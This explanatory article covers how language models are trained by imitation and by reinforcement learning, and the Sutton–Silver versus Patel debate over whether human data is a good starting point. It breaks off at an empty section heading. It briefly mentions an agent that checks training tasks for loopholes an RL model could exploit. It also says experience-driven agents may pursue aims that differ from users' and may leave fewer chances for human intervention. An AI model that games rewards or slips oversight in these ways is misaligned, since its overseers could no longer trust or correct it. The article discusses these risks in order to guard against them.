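# Combining imitation learning and learning from experience in language-model training

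## How language models learn from text and from reward

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers train such models in two ways. In imitation learning, the model learns to produce what a demonstrator, usually a person, produced in the same situation. For a language model, this mostly means learning to continue text that people wrote. In learning from experience, the model acts, some process scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In 2026, developers usually combine the two, starting with imitation, though researchers disagree about whether imitation is a good place to start.

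### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models. The five larger ones have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest has to fit on a phone, so its vocabulary has only 64,256 tokens, and it needs more tokens for the same text.

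Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training compares them with the token that really came next. The measure of error, the loss, is

loss = −log p(actual next token, given all the tokens before it)

Suppose a training text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, given the text up to and including "is", assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.69. It would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. The loss is therefore much larger when the model gives the correct word a very low probability than when it is only mildly unsure.

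The loss for a passage is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the total is about 3.2. This equals −log 0.04, where 0.04 is the product of the three probabilities and therefore the probability the model gave the whole passage. Lowering the loss thus means making the text that people wrote more probable. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) affects the loss, then changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces it.

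During next-token training, the model predicts each token from the true text that precedes it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice under its usual name, teacher forcing. When the model is in use, it has to continue from the tokens it has just produced. Next-token training therefore covers the situations that arise in human writing but leaves out most of those that the model's own mistakes would lead to.

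To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Used this way, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The network is the same whether people treat it as a predictor or a policy.

### Acting and learning from the result

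Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting its behaviour from its experience of interacting with its environment. A chess program can learn this way. Its actions are moves, the consequences are new positions, and the reward may be a single number at the end of the game, one for a win and zero for a loss. This reward grades what the program did without telling it which moves were right, whereas next-token training supplies the correct answer at every step.

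A language model may generate thousands of tokens in one complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, before it receives any reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons which answers they prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running software tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose RLVR for the Mellum 2 model because every prompt they used allowed an unambiguous check. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose errors could have obscured the learning signal. However, RLVR only covers tasks for which somebody can write such a check.

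Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The correct answer is 1. The model writes eight solutions, each with its reasoning and a final number. The solutions differ because the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two end in 1 and six end in other numbers. The checker tests only the final number, and gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

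The model now has to learn from these eight numbers. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer with the others in its group, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

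In the example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these values.

A rare success receives a larger advantage than a common one. If seven of the eight answers had been right, each correct answer would have received only +0.38, and the single failure would have received −2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Verma (2026) calls this "advantage collapse" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* and treats it as a persistent risk of all-or-nothing rewards. A problem is useful for GRPO only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so GRPO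 depends heavily on what the model can already do before RL begins.

The full objective adds two brakes. Write ρ for the new probability of a token divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

The clip function keeps ρ within a small distance ε of one. Once an update has pushed a token that far in the favoured direction, pushing it further does not increase the objective. The last term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, often the model before RL. Clipping and the KL penalty both keep a few lucky answers from moving the model far from what it had already learned.

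GRPO's forerunner, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the same clip, but it compares an answer's reward with an estimate from an additional network. This network learns how much reward to expect and is typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the network's memory and computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, however, that developers often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with the older methods, because GRPO values each answer only by comparing it with the others in its group.

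The original GRPO experiment used a pool of about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers per question. A learned reward model scored the answers; GRPO was only later combined with the checking program of RLVR. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so reinforcing a correct answer also reinforces any mistakes in its steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step, which requires a model that can judge steps.

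### The order of the stages

Most developers in 2026 run the two kinds of learning in successive stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one.

| Stage | Training material | Signal | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of web text, code and papers | Next-token loss | Examples, mostly human |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected mix: mathematics, code, long documents | Next-token loss | Examples by people and by other models |
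| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with chosen answers | Next-token loss on the answers | Examples by people and by other models |
| RL | Tasks with a checker or a reward model | Reward | The model's own attempts |

Pretraining took most of the computing for the K2 Team's largest model and covered 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training used 1.9 trillion tokens, and SFT used another 330 billion. The stages after mid-training, together called post-training, lasted 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of RL.

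Pretraining produces a base model, which has most of the knowledge and general command of language that the finished system will have, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Mid-training keeps the same objective and changes the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as preparation for RL, which makes habits such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end common enough for reward to strengthen them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the objectives of SFT and pretraining. Both are sums of next-token log-probabilities, but SFT counts only the tokens of the answer and takes the prompt as given. Pretraining, mid-training and SFT are therefore all imitation, and only RL learns from what happens when the model acts.

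The order of stages within post-training varies. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes the standard paradigm as SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation. The eight-stage recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with SFT on about nine million examples, followed by separate rounds of RL for reasoning, coding and following instructions, three stages for tool use, and finally RLHF for qualities that no program can check. The K2 Team put RL before SFT for its largest model. It trained five specialist copies by RL, merged them by averaging their weights, and then used SFT to repair the remaining weaknesses.

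On-policy distillation falls between the two columns of the table. The model writes its own answers, as in RL, but learns to match the probability that a teacher model gives to each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used this method to combine specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, each of which had first been trained with SFT and GRPO.

The text that models learn to imitate is no longer all written by people. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic, including worked solutions to maths problems and rewritten documents. DeepSeek-AI was more cautious and filtered out machine-written text that added little information, reasoning that it mostly restates what the corpus already contains. The loss function is the same whoever wrote the text, so a model trained on another model's solutions is still imitating, and it indirectly imitates the people whose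 writing trained the first model.

The RL stage also depends on people, who choose the problems, store the right answers or write the tests, and decide what counts as success. DeepSeek-AI notes that good training tasks have traditionally taken substantial manual effort, and it now gives much of that work to models. Its coding tasks start from public software projects and from the working sessions of employees and partners. One AI agent checks that a project runs and allows automatic testing, then picks a starting point and designs the evaluation. A second builds the environment and removes traces that would give away the solution. Several others attempt the task, an inspector checks their attempts for faulty tests and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes the problems the inspector finds. DeepSeek-AI also trains models to build tasks, rewarding those that are difficult and free of serious flaws,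 though it still calls the ability "far from perfect". People now do less of the work on each task, but they wrote the software, did much of the work in the recorded sessions and set the standard for a good task.

### How the dispute began

The current argument over this recipe dates from April 2025, when David Silver, first author of the papers on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, released a preprint of a book chapter for MIT Press on the "era of experience". Crouse (2025) covered it on 24 April in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton* (2025), released on 26 September, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether imitation gives a model a good prior, a sense of which approaches are reasonable, from which it can go on to learn by experience. Sutton said that it does not. In a written reply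 on 4 October, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel wrote that imitation learning can help models learn better from ground truth, meaning results that settle whether an answer or an action was right.

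## The case for learning from experience alone

Sutton and Silver hold that a machine should get its knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and that a model trained to imitate text has learned something else. Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start, but accepts in principle that a machine can have knowledge before it begins to learn. Silver goes further, and his new company plans to use no human data at all.

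### What text leaves out

Sutton's "no" to Patel depends on what he means by "prior". He takes prior knowledge to be an initial belief about what is true, so there has to be a truth for it to be about. An agent with a goal has one, because the right action is the one that brings reward. If a person advises a chess program to bring its knights out early, the program can test that advice by playing games. Next-token training offers no such test. When a model is trained to answer a customer who complains about a late delivery, the loss depends on which replies people tend to write, not on whether the customer comes back.

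Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed, because predicting tokens does not change the world they come from. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a system that only predicts is not intelligent, however good its predictions.

Patel then pointed to the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case because a machine can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn those of a physical one. This concession narrows his argument a good deal. Once a task has a checker, it has a right answer, and the probability the base model assigned to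 that answer beforehand is a belief that can be tested with the checker. His remaining argument is that a model cannot learn from pretraining alone which of its habits are good, which matters most for tasks nobody knows how to check.

Sutton also denies that language models have a model of the world. In his sense, a world model predicts what will happen if the agent does something, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. Patel objected that a language model, if asked, will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised if the user did something else, and would not adjust, so it would learn nothing from the failed prediction.

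Sutton underrates text. A programmer's log contains commands followed by the computer's output, and a laboratory report contains a procedure followed by a measurement. To predict the tokens of the output or the measurement, a model has to predict an event. But somebody else chose the command or procedure, and during pretraining the model cannot try a different one to see what changes. Sutton's point about surprise is sounder, as long as a model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

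Sutton also objects that language models learn from situations paired with the action a person took in them, a kind of data that ordinary life does not supply. He gave an example in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris now knows the answer, but nobody has shown the pupil which muscle movements will produce the word. Javed, a former student of Sutton's who co-founded a company with him, added that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. A machine that depends on examples of correct actions therefore has nothing to learn from once its training data ends.

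This argument seems right for physical movement but is weaker for text, because writers and models both produce text. The training data contains the writer's actions, token by token, so the model does not have to infer the hidden movements behind them. Users can also provide examples after release by rewriting a model's drafts, if the system can learn from those rewrites.

### A world too big to teach in advance

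Sutton's broadest argument is the "big world hypothesis", which Javed has written up as a paper. It holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton finds this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed gives the example of the two largest AI systems in existence, which are equally complex, so neither can hold a full model of the other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in. Nobody knows that part in advance, so the agent has to keep learning when it gets there. In his talk with Patel, Sutton applied this to new employees, who become useful by learning what particular clients like and how a particular company works, which no training course could have covered.

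Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia Capital interviewers, asked whether developers could get around the problem with synthetic data. Sutton called that "a big mistake". He argued that the program that generates the data is small, so the world it generates is small too, and will leave out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed was more concerned about who decides which synthetic data is good. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what data it needs, while a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. Huang replied that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that teams of engineers build those simulations, find out where they differ from real roads, and fix them. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and fix it itself.

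All this is a good reason for learning to continue, but it doesn't show where learning should begin. Javed said developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but he objects to models that stop learning afterwards. Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of earlier robots, which would make human data unnecessary for them, though the first robot would still have to start from something.

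### The argument from history

Sutton advises against starting from human knowledge because of the history of AI, not because he thinks it is wrong in principle. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

In chess, the program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and geometric shapes. Sutton sees the same pattern in all four fields. Researchers build in knowledge, which is satisfying and helps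 at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning.

Sutton thinks this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, but not by much within the span of one project. A researcher who treats the available computing as fixed has few ways to improve a system other than adding human knowledge, which takes time away from methods that scale. People become attached to the approach they have invested in, and the added knowledge makes the system more complicated and so harder to scale. When Patel asked why developers could not begin with a language model and add experience later, Sutton answered with this history. He said that starting from human knowledge never has to be bad, but in practice it always has been, because people get locked in, though he added that he was speculating about the reason.

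Sutton's claim is a generalisation about how researchers behave, drawn from cases he picked, rather than a result about learning algorithms. It could be true even if human data always made learning faster. He told Patel that it is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. It would count against him if, in several fields and with similar computing power, systems that started with human data and then learned from experience kept up with or stayed ahead of systems that started without it, and for him if they were overtaken and could not catch up. But Sutton says that the breakthroughs come "eventually" and sets no time limit, so a defender can always say that the overtaking has yet to happen.

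It is also unclear whether language models belong on the winning or losing side of the lesson. The losing systems in the essay contained knowledge that researchers had put in by hand. Sutton put deep learning for speech, with its "huge training sets", on the winning side, though such sets typically consist of recordings that people have transcribed. When Sequoia Capital asked him about language models, he called them both a positive and a negative example, because they allowed an enormous increase in computing but depend on a finite internet. He predicts that this dependence will eventually hold them back.

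Javed thinks the lock-in is already visible. He says that a new kind of learning algorithm will almost certainly do worse than current models at first, and that large laboratories with a product to sell cannot accept a period of worse results. Yet the same laboratories have added large amounts of RL to their pretrained models, so they can evidently adopt learning from experience while still starting from human data. It is not yet known whether they would give up that starting point if it began to limit them, because none has had to make that choice.

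### The programme of the era of experience

Silver and Sutton turned these criticisms into a research programme. Their first premise is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. That data also does not contain new theorems and discoveries. A fixed method of generating synthetic data will help only until the agent outgrows it, whereas an agent's own experience changes as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton do not require the agent to start without human data. AlphaProof, their example from mathematics, first learned from human proofs.

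The programme has four parts. Agents should learn from long streams of experience, act directly on their environment, receive rewards from it, and plan using what they have learned about it.

A chatbot typically handles a short exchange and carries little or nothing over to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep adapting for months or years, such as a health assistant that follows a person's sleep, activity and diet and changes its advice as the trends change. The difficulty is that reward may come long after the actions that earned it. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, on which he published in 1988. The agent learns a value function V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from any given situation. After each step it calculates

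δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is the reward received on the way, and γ is a number at or just below one that discounts later rewards. A chess program might put its chance of winning at 0.5, capture a piece, and then put it at 0.7. There is no reward yet, so with γ = 1, δ = +0.2. The program raises its estimate for the old position and makes the capture more likely in future, without waiting for the game to end. Sutton told Patel that startup founders learn in the same way when a step forward makes a distant payoff look more likely.

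Patel doubted that the reward, a single number, could carry enough information for an agent to learn a whole job. Sutton agreed that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from. His agent has a policy, a value function, a perception component that identifies the agent's situation, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, which provides far more information than the reward.

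Most language models have mainly exchanged text with a user. Silver and Sutton want agents to run code, operate computers through the same screens people use, and control telescopes or laboratory robots, so that the agents can try things no person would have thought of.

Rewards matter more to the argument. In RLHF, people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and believe it limits performance, since an agent cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with a move by AlphaGo that expert commentators took for a mistake but that later helped win the game. Human raters might have marked it down. A grounded reward instead measures the consequences of an action. People can still supply this kind of reward, for example by eating a cake and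 reporting that it was good, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is prejudging.

To decide which consequences should count, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network that turns measurements into a reward according to what the user wants. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The agent learns to get as much of this reward as it can, while the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the network to correct a formula that rewards the wrong thing. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of autonomous learning. The scheme depends on users noticing when something has gone wrong, and Silver and Sutton admit that it does not guarantee that the agent's aims will match the user's.

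The last part of the programme is planning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to find better ones by learning how to think from experience. They also want agents to test their thinking against the world. They write that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that only imitated people would have kept the explanation it was taught. Silver used belief in a flat earth as an example of this in a 2026 interview with Wired.

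The history supports experiment, but not starting without existing knowledge, because the people who replaced Newtonian mechanics had studied it first. Javed gave Sequoia Capital a similar account of the process, in which someone who has accumulated existing knowledge forms new abstractions from experience and uses them to discover more.

Learning from experience on physical systems can also be slow, expensive and risky. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists at a meeting in Heidelberg. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad explained that an RL system could in principle learn to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but a single error could send the beam into the wall and melt the pipe. Kyle Cranmer observed that RL does well where attempts are fast and almost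 free, as in Go, whereas every experiment on a physical system takes time and money. Silver agreed that RL suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes and so avoid large ones. He and Sutton had already acknowledged that physical experience is slow, and counted this as a possible safety benefit because it could limit how fast AI improves itself. The risks they listed included fewer opportunities for people to intervene and systems that are harder to interpret.

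### Do animals and infants imitate?

Sutton believes that the way infants and animals learn supports his view. When Patel remarked that children begin by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to follow. He said psychologists know of basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He considers school a late and peculiar exception, and squirrels learn about the world without it. Silver made a similar argument in Heidelberg, where Harris saw him show a video of a baby picking up toys, handling them and putting them down.

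Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills build up over generations. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes a long series of steps, and no individual could reason them all out. People copy their elders and perhaps make small changes. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) has an even better example, the preparation of bitter manioc in the Amazon. The root contains compounds that release cyanide, and removing them takes several days of scraping, washing, boiling and waiting. Someone who skipped most of this work would still get rid of the bitter taste and feel fine, because the poisoning can take years to show. Trial and error would therefore teach that person to skip steps that copying preserves, even though the people copying may not know what the steps are for.

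The evidence on very young infants is more favourable to Sutton. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths, and textbooks cited this as proof that imitation is inborn. Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly over their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that the infants were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one as after seeing the same one. Meltzoff and others disputed the study's methods and found in the same data that infants did copy tongue movements. Researchers still disagree about whether newborns imitate at all.

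There is much less doubt that older infants imitate. In a 1988 study by Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by leaning forward and touching a panel with the forehead. A week later, about two-thirds of them did the same, while none of the infants who had not seen it did. Children also copy more faithfully than apes. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so the steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but the children kept copying them.

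Sutton may well be right about the first months of life, but he is wrong if he means that imitation plays no basic part in how people learn. He has a fair point about mechanism, since a child who copies the forehead trick has seen the act but still has to work out the movements. When Patel put Henrich's argument to him, Sutton accepted it and called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. Sutton and Patel's main disagreement is about which part of intelligence is hard to build. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding a human, while Patel wants to know what allowed humans, and no other animal, to reach the moon. Biology cannot settle this question for machines, and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he takes animals as an inspiration, not a constraint.

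### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now have companies trying to put the idea into practice. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. He has said it will aim for "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Four of the six people who joined as cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Kahn also reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. The British government invested through its fund Sovereign AI (2026), which also gives startups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to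 Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

The clearest description of the method comes from two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They write that the system will have no pretraining and no human data, and will discover everything from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own actions. They hope that it will rediscover language, mathematics and science and then go beyond them. As a precedent they cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. They also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton's big world hypothesis poses a problem for this part of Silver's plan, because a world built by people will be small, and what it contains will depend on what its builders thought of. Huang and Lin do not explain how the company plans to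 deal with this. Kahn's account from September covers staff, money and computing power, and mentions no experimental results.

Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Javed, is smaller and starts from a different problem. Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and resents only that people treat them as the whole of AI. He told Sequoia Capital that language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He did not derive the figure, and it is best read as saying that most of the work remains.

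Oak's plan grew out of the Alberta Plan, a list of 12 steps that Sutton set out in 2022. An early step is to get neural networks to learn continually without losing what they already know. Many of the later steps concern abstraction. A person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight, not about each leg movement on the way to the gate, and Sutton wants an agent to discover such abstractions for itself, learn what they lead to, and plan with them. He says that no existing system really learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he admits there may be odd counterexamples. Javed makes the narrower claim that no existing system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. Sutton's greatest ambition for the company is to build a mind that can keep changing and stay coherent, whereas developers of language models correct the model once and then freeze it.

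The two founders also aim to run a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more power. Sutton's estimate assumes that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which is about a 100-fold improvement in ten years. A system that needs 2,000 watts now would then need 20, and Javed believes that the right algorithms could already use less than 2,000 watts.

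## The case for imitation first and experience after

In his October 2025 reply to Sutton, Patel argues that a model that has learned to imitate people can start learning from experience on tasks where an untrained network would never get started. He does not claim that human text can teach a machine everything.

### The argument step by step

Patel set out his reasons informally on the Dwarkesh Podcast. They amount to three premises and a conclusion:

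1. RL needs some successes to learn from. If no attempt at a task ever earns a reward, the model gets no hint of what to do differently.
2. On hard tasks, such as solving an olympiad problem or writing a whole application, a network with random weights will practically never succeed, but a model of human text sometimes will.
3. A useful start need not be part of the final method.
4. Therefore, imitation can help a model learn from ground truth.

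The premise that RL needs successes is close to a mathematical fact. In GRPO, a group of answers that all fail produces advantages of zero. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose that an answer has to consist of 20 particular tokens. A network that picks at random from the K2 Team's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens gets all 20 right with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁸, and no amount of computing makes up for that. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 gets all 20 right with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. In 64 attempts, the number used in the original GRPO experiment, it has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Most real tasks accept many different answers, which improves the odds for both, but the random network would still almost never succeed.

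Human text is only one source of early successes. A developer can also start with easier tasks or reward partial progress. Even a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself, which is how a Go program could start from scratch. Whether a model needs human text before it can learn a hard task is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task. Patel points out that models that began with human text have used RL to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write working applications. He adds that nobody could have achieved this by RL from scratch, but that is his judgement about what known methods can do.

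An early failure at OpenAI supports that judgement. Years before strong language models existed, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, worked there on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The blog post *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) reports that these agents started from scratch and did not work, whereas today's start from a pretrained model. An agent that clicks at random on a web page almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives a reward. Patel's argument predicts this failure, though a single project with the small networks of its time can't show that the same approach would fail with today's computing power.

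Patel's premise that a starting method need not be part of the final method is conceptual. He compares critics of pretraining to someone who tells a dairy worker to stop heating the milk because people will drink it cold. Sutton could accept this premise, since he told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. But he doubts that developers who start with human data will manage to move beyond it. Patel also needs this empirical claim to be true if his argument is to guide anyone's plans.

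### How much Patel claims

The view that imitation and experience belong together can mean several things, and Patel does not hold all of them.

| Claim | Patel's view in October 2025 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of learning can be combined | Yes | RL that fails to improve pretrained models |
| The best systems of today need both | Yes | A system without human data that matches them at, say, general programming |
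| The combination will remain the best method | Probably not | A learner that starts from nothing and overtakes them across many fields |

Developers have already shown that combining imitation learning with learning from experience works, but it is less certain that today's systems need both. The main evidence that they do is that no system has learned to program or do research without human text, but few people have tried to build one with comparable resources.

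On the last claim, Patel largely agrees with Sutton. He asks whether people, or the first AIs as capable as people, will eventually find a general technique that needs no initial knowledge and outperforms everything before it, and he answers "Probably yes." He reads the history of Go the same way, since the program that began with human games was already superhuman and the one that began without them was better. Patel concludes that human data is not necessarily harmful but stops helping much at a large enough scale.

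Patel also restates Sutton's case and in some ways makes it stronger. Most of a language model's computing goes into answering users, and the model learns nothing while doing it. Even RL takes place in what Patel calls "human furnished playgrounds", which teach the skills developers have chosen.

The two men therefore disagree mainly about the route. Sutton expects people who start from human knowledge to get stuck with it. Patel expects that if language models reach human-level intelligence first, they will build successors that are almost certainly based on Sutton's vision. In that case, a language model might contribute more by designing its successor than by supplying the starting weights. It could write the code for a learner that never sees human text, which would fulfill both Patel's prediction and Silver's plan.

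### Human data as fossil fuel

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, called data the fossil fuel of AI, a comparison that both sides have since adopted. He was speaking at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He said that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", and predicted that pretraining as people know it will end. CEOInterviews published the transcript as *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*.

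Patel accepted that the supply is finite, but denied that this makes language models a dead end. Fossil fuels are not renewable either, yet in his view civilisation could not have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants without a cheap and plentiful source of energy in between.

Silver used the same image in April 2026 to argue for leaving human data behind. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he calls human data a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and compares systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. He said he left Google DeepMind because he wanted a laboratory devoted entirely to such systems. Silver and Patel agree that human data has been useful and that something else will probably replace it, but Silver thinks the time to switch has come.

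The comparison refutes the argument that using a resource must have been a mistake if it will run out or if the final system will not use it. But showing that AI needed human text in the first place requires evidence about AI, such as the failure of the early web agents.

The fossil fuel analogy also fails on the point Sutton objects to. A solar panel made with coal power works like any other, but a network that has learned from human text takes human habits into its next stage of training. Sutton worries that those habits, or the researchers' attachment to them, will limit what comes later. The history of fossil fuels supports Sutton more than Patel here. Their lasting effects came mostly through pipelines, filling stations and companies with an interest in keeping them, which slowed the change to other energy sources.

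Data also doesn't run out the way oil does. The Decoder noted in its report on the talk that people can copy data files, and suggested that Sutskever was more concerned about the limited knowledge the files contain. A developer can train on the same page many times, but with less and less benefit. Silver's renewable fuel has limits too, because an agent that learns from experience needs computing power and an environment it can still learn from. Silver intends to put his agents in simulations, and WIRED found him cagey about what these would look like.

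Evidence that Silver has chosen the right moment may take a while to arrive. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* puts the median date for the company's first public result in early 2028 and forecasts that the result will come from games or simulated environments. Success in another game would be weak evidence about whether an agent can do without human text in programming or medicine.

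### Does a model of people count as a model of the world?

Sutton had objected that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel replied in October that it hardly matters whether the prior is called a world model or a model of humans, so long as it gets the system started on learning from results. He also criticised the definition. Language models teach him biology and history with great flexibility, and he argues that denying them a world model because nobody trained them specifically to predict the effects of their actions defines the term by how a system was built and ignores what it can do.

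Patel is right that the training method alone doesn't determine what a system can predict. His example is weak, though, because a model can learn to explain biology well by reading many good explanations. Having the model change something and predict the result would be more informative. For instance, it could edit a program and name the software tests that will now fail. RL on coding tasks trains a closely related skill, since it rewards edits that work. Sutton's description therefore fits a base model better than the models people use, and Patel made the same point about the models of 2025.

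Silver's flat-earth example has a similar problem. He told WIRED that a language model released among people who believed in a flat earth would keep that belief if it could not interact with the world, even if it went on improving its own code. Patel had already granted something similar, writing that a model trained on the data of 1900 would not come up with relativity. Both examples support adding experience, which Patel also wants, but not leaving out the text. A year later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposed a similar test, which would measure progress by how fast an AI that had seen nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

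### Pretraining in place of evolution

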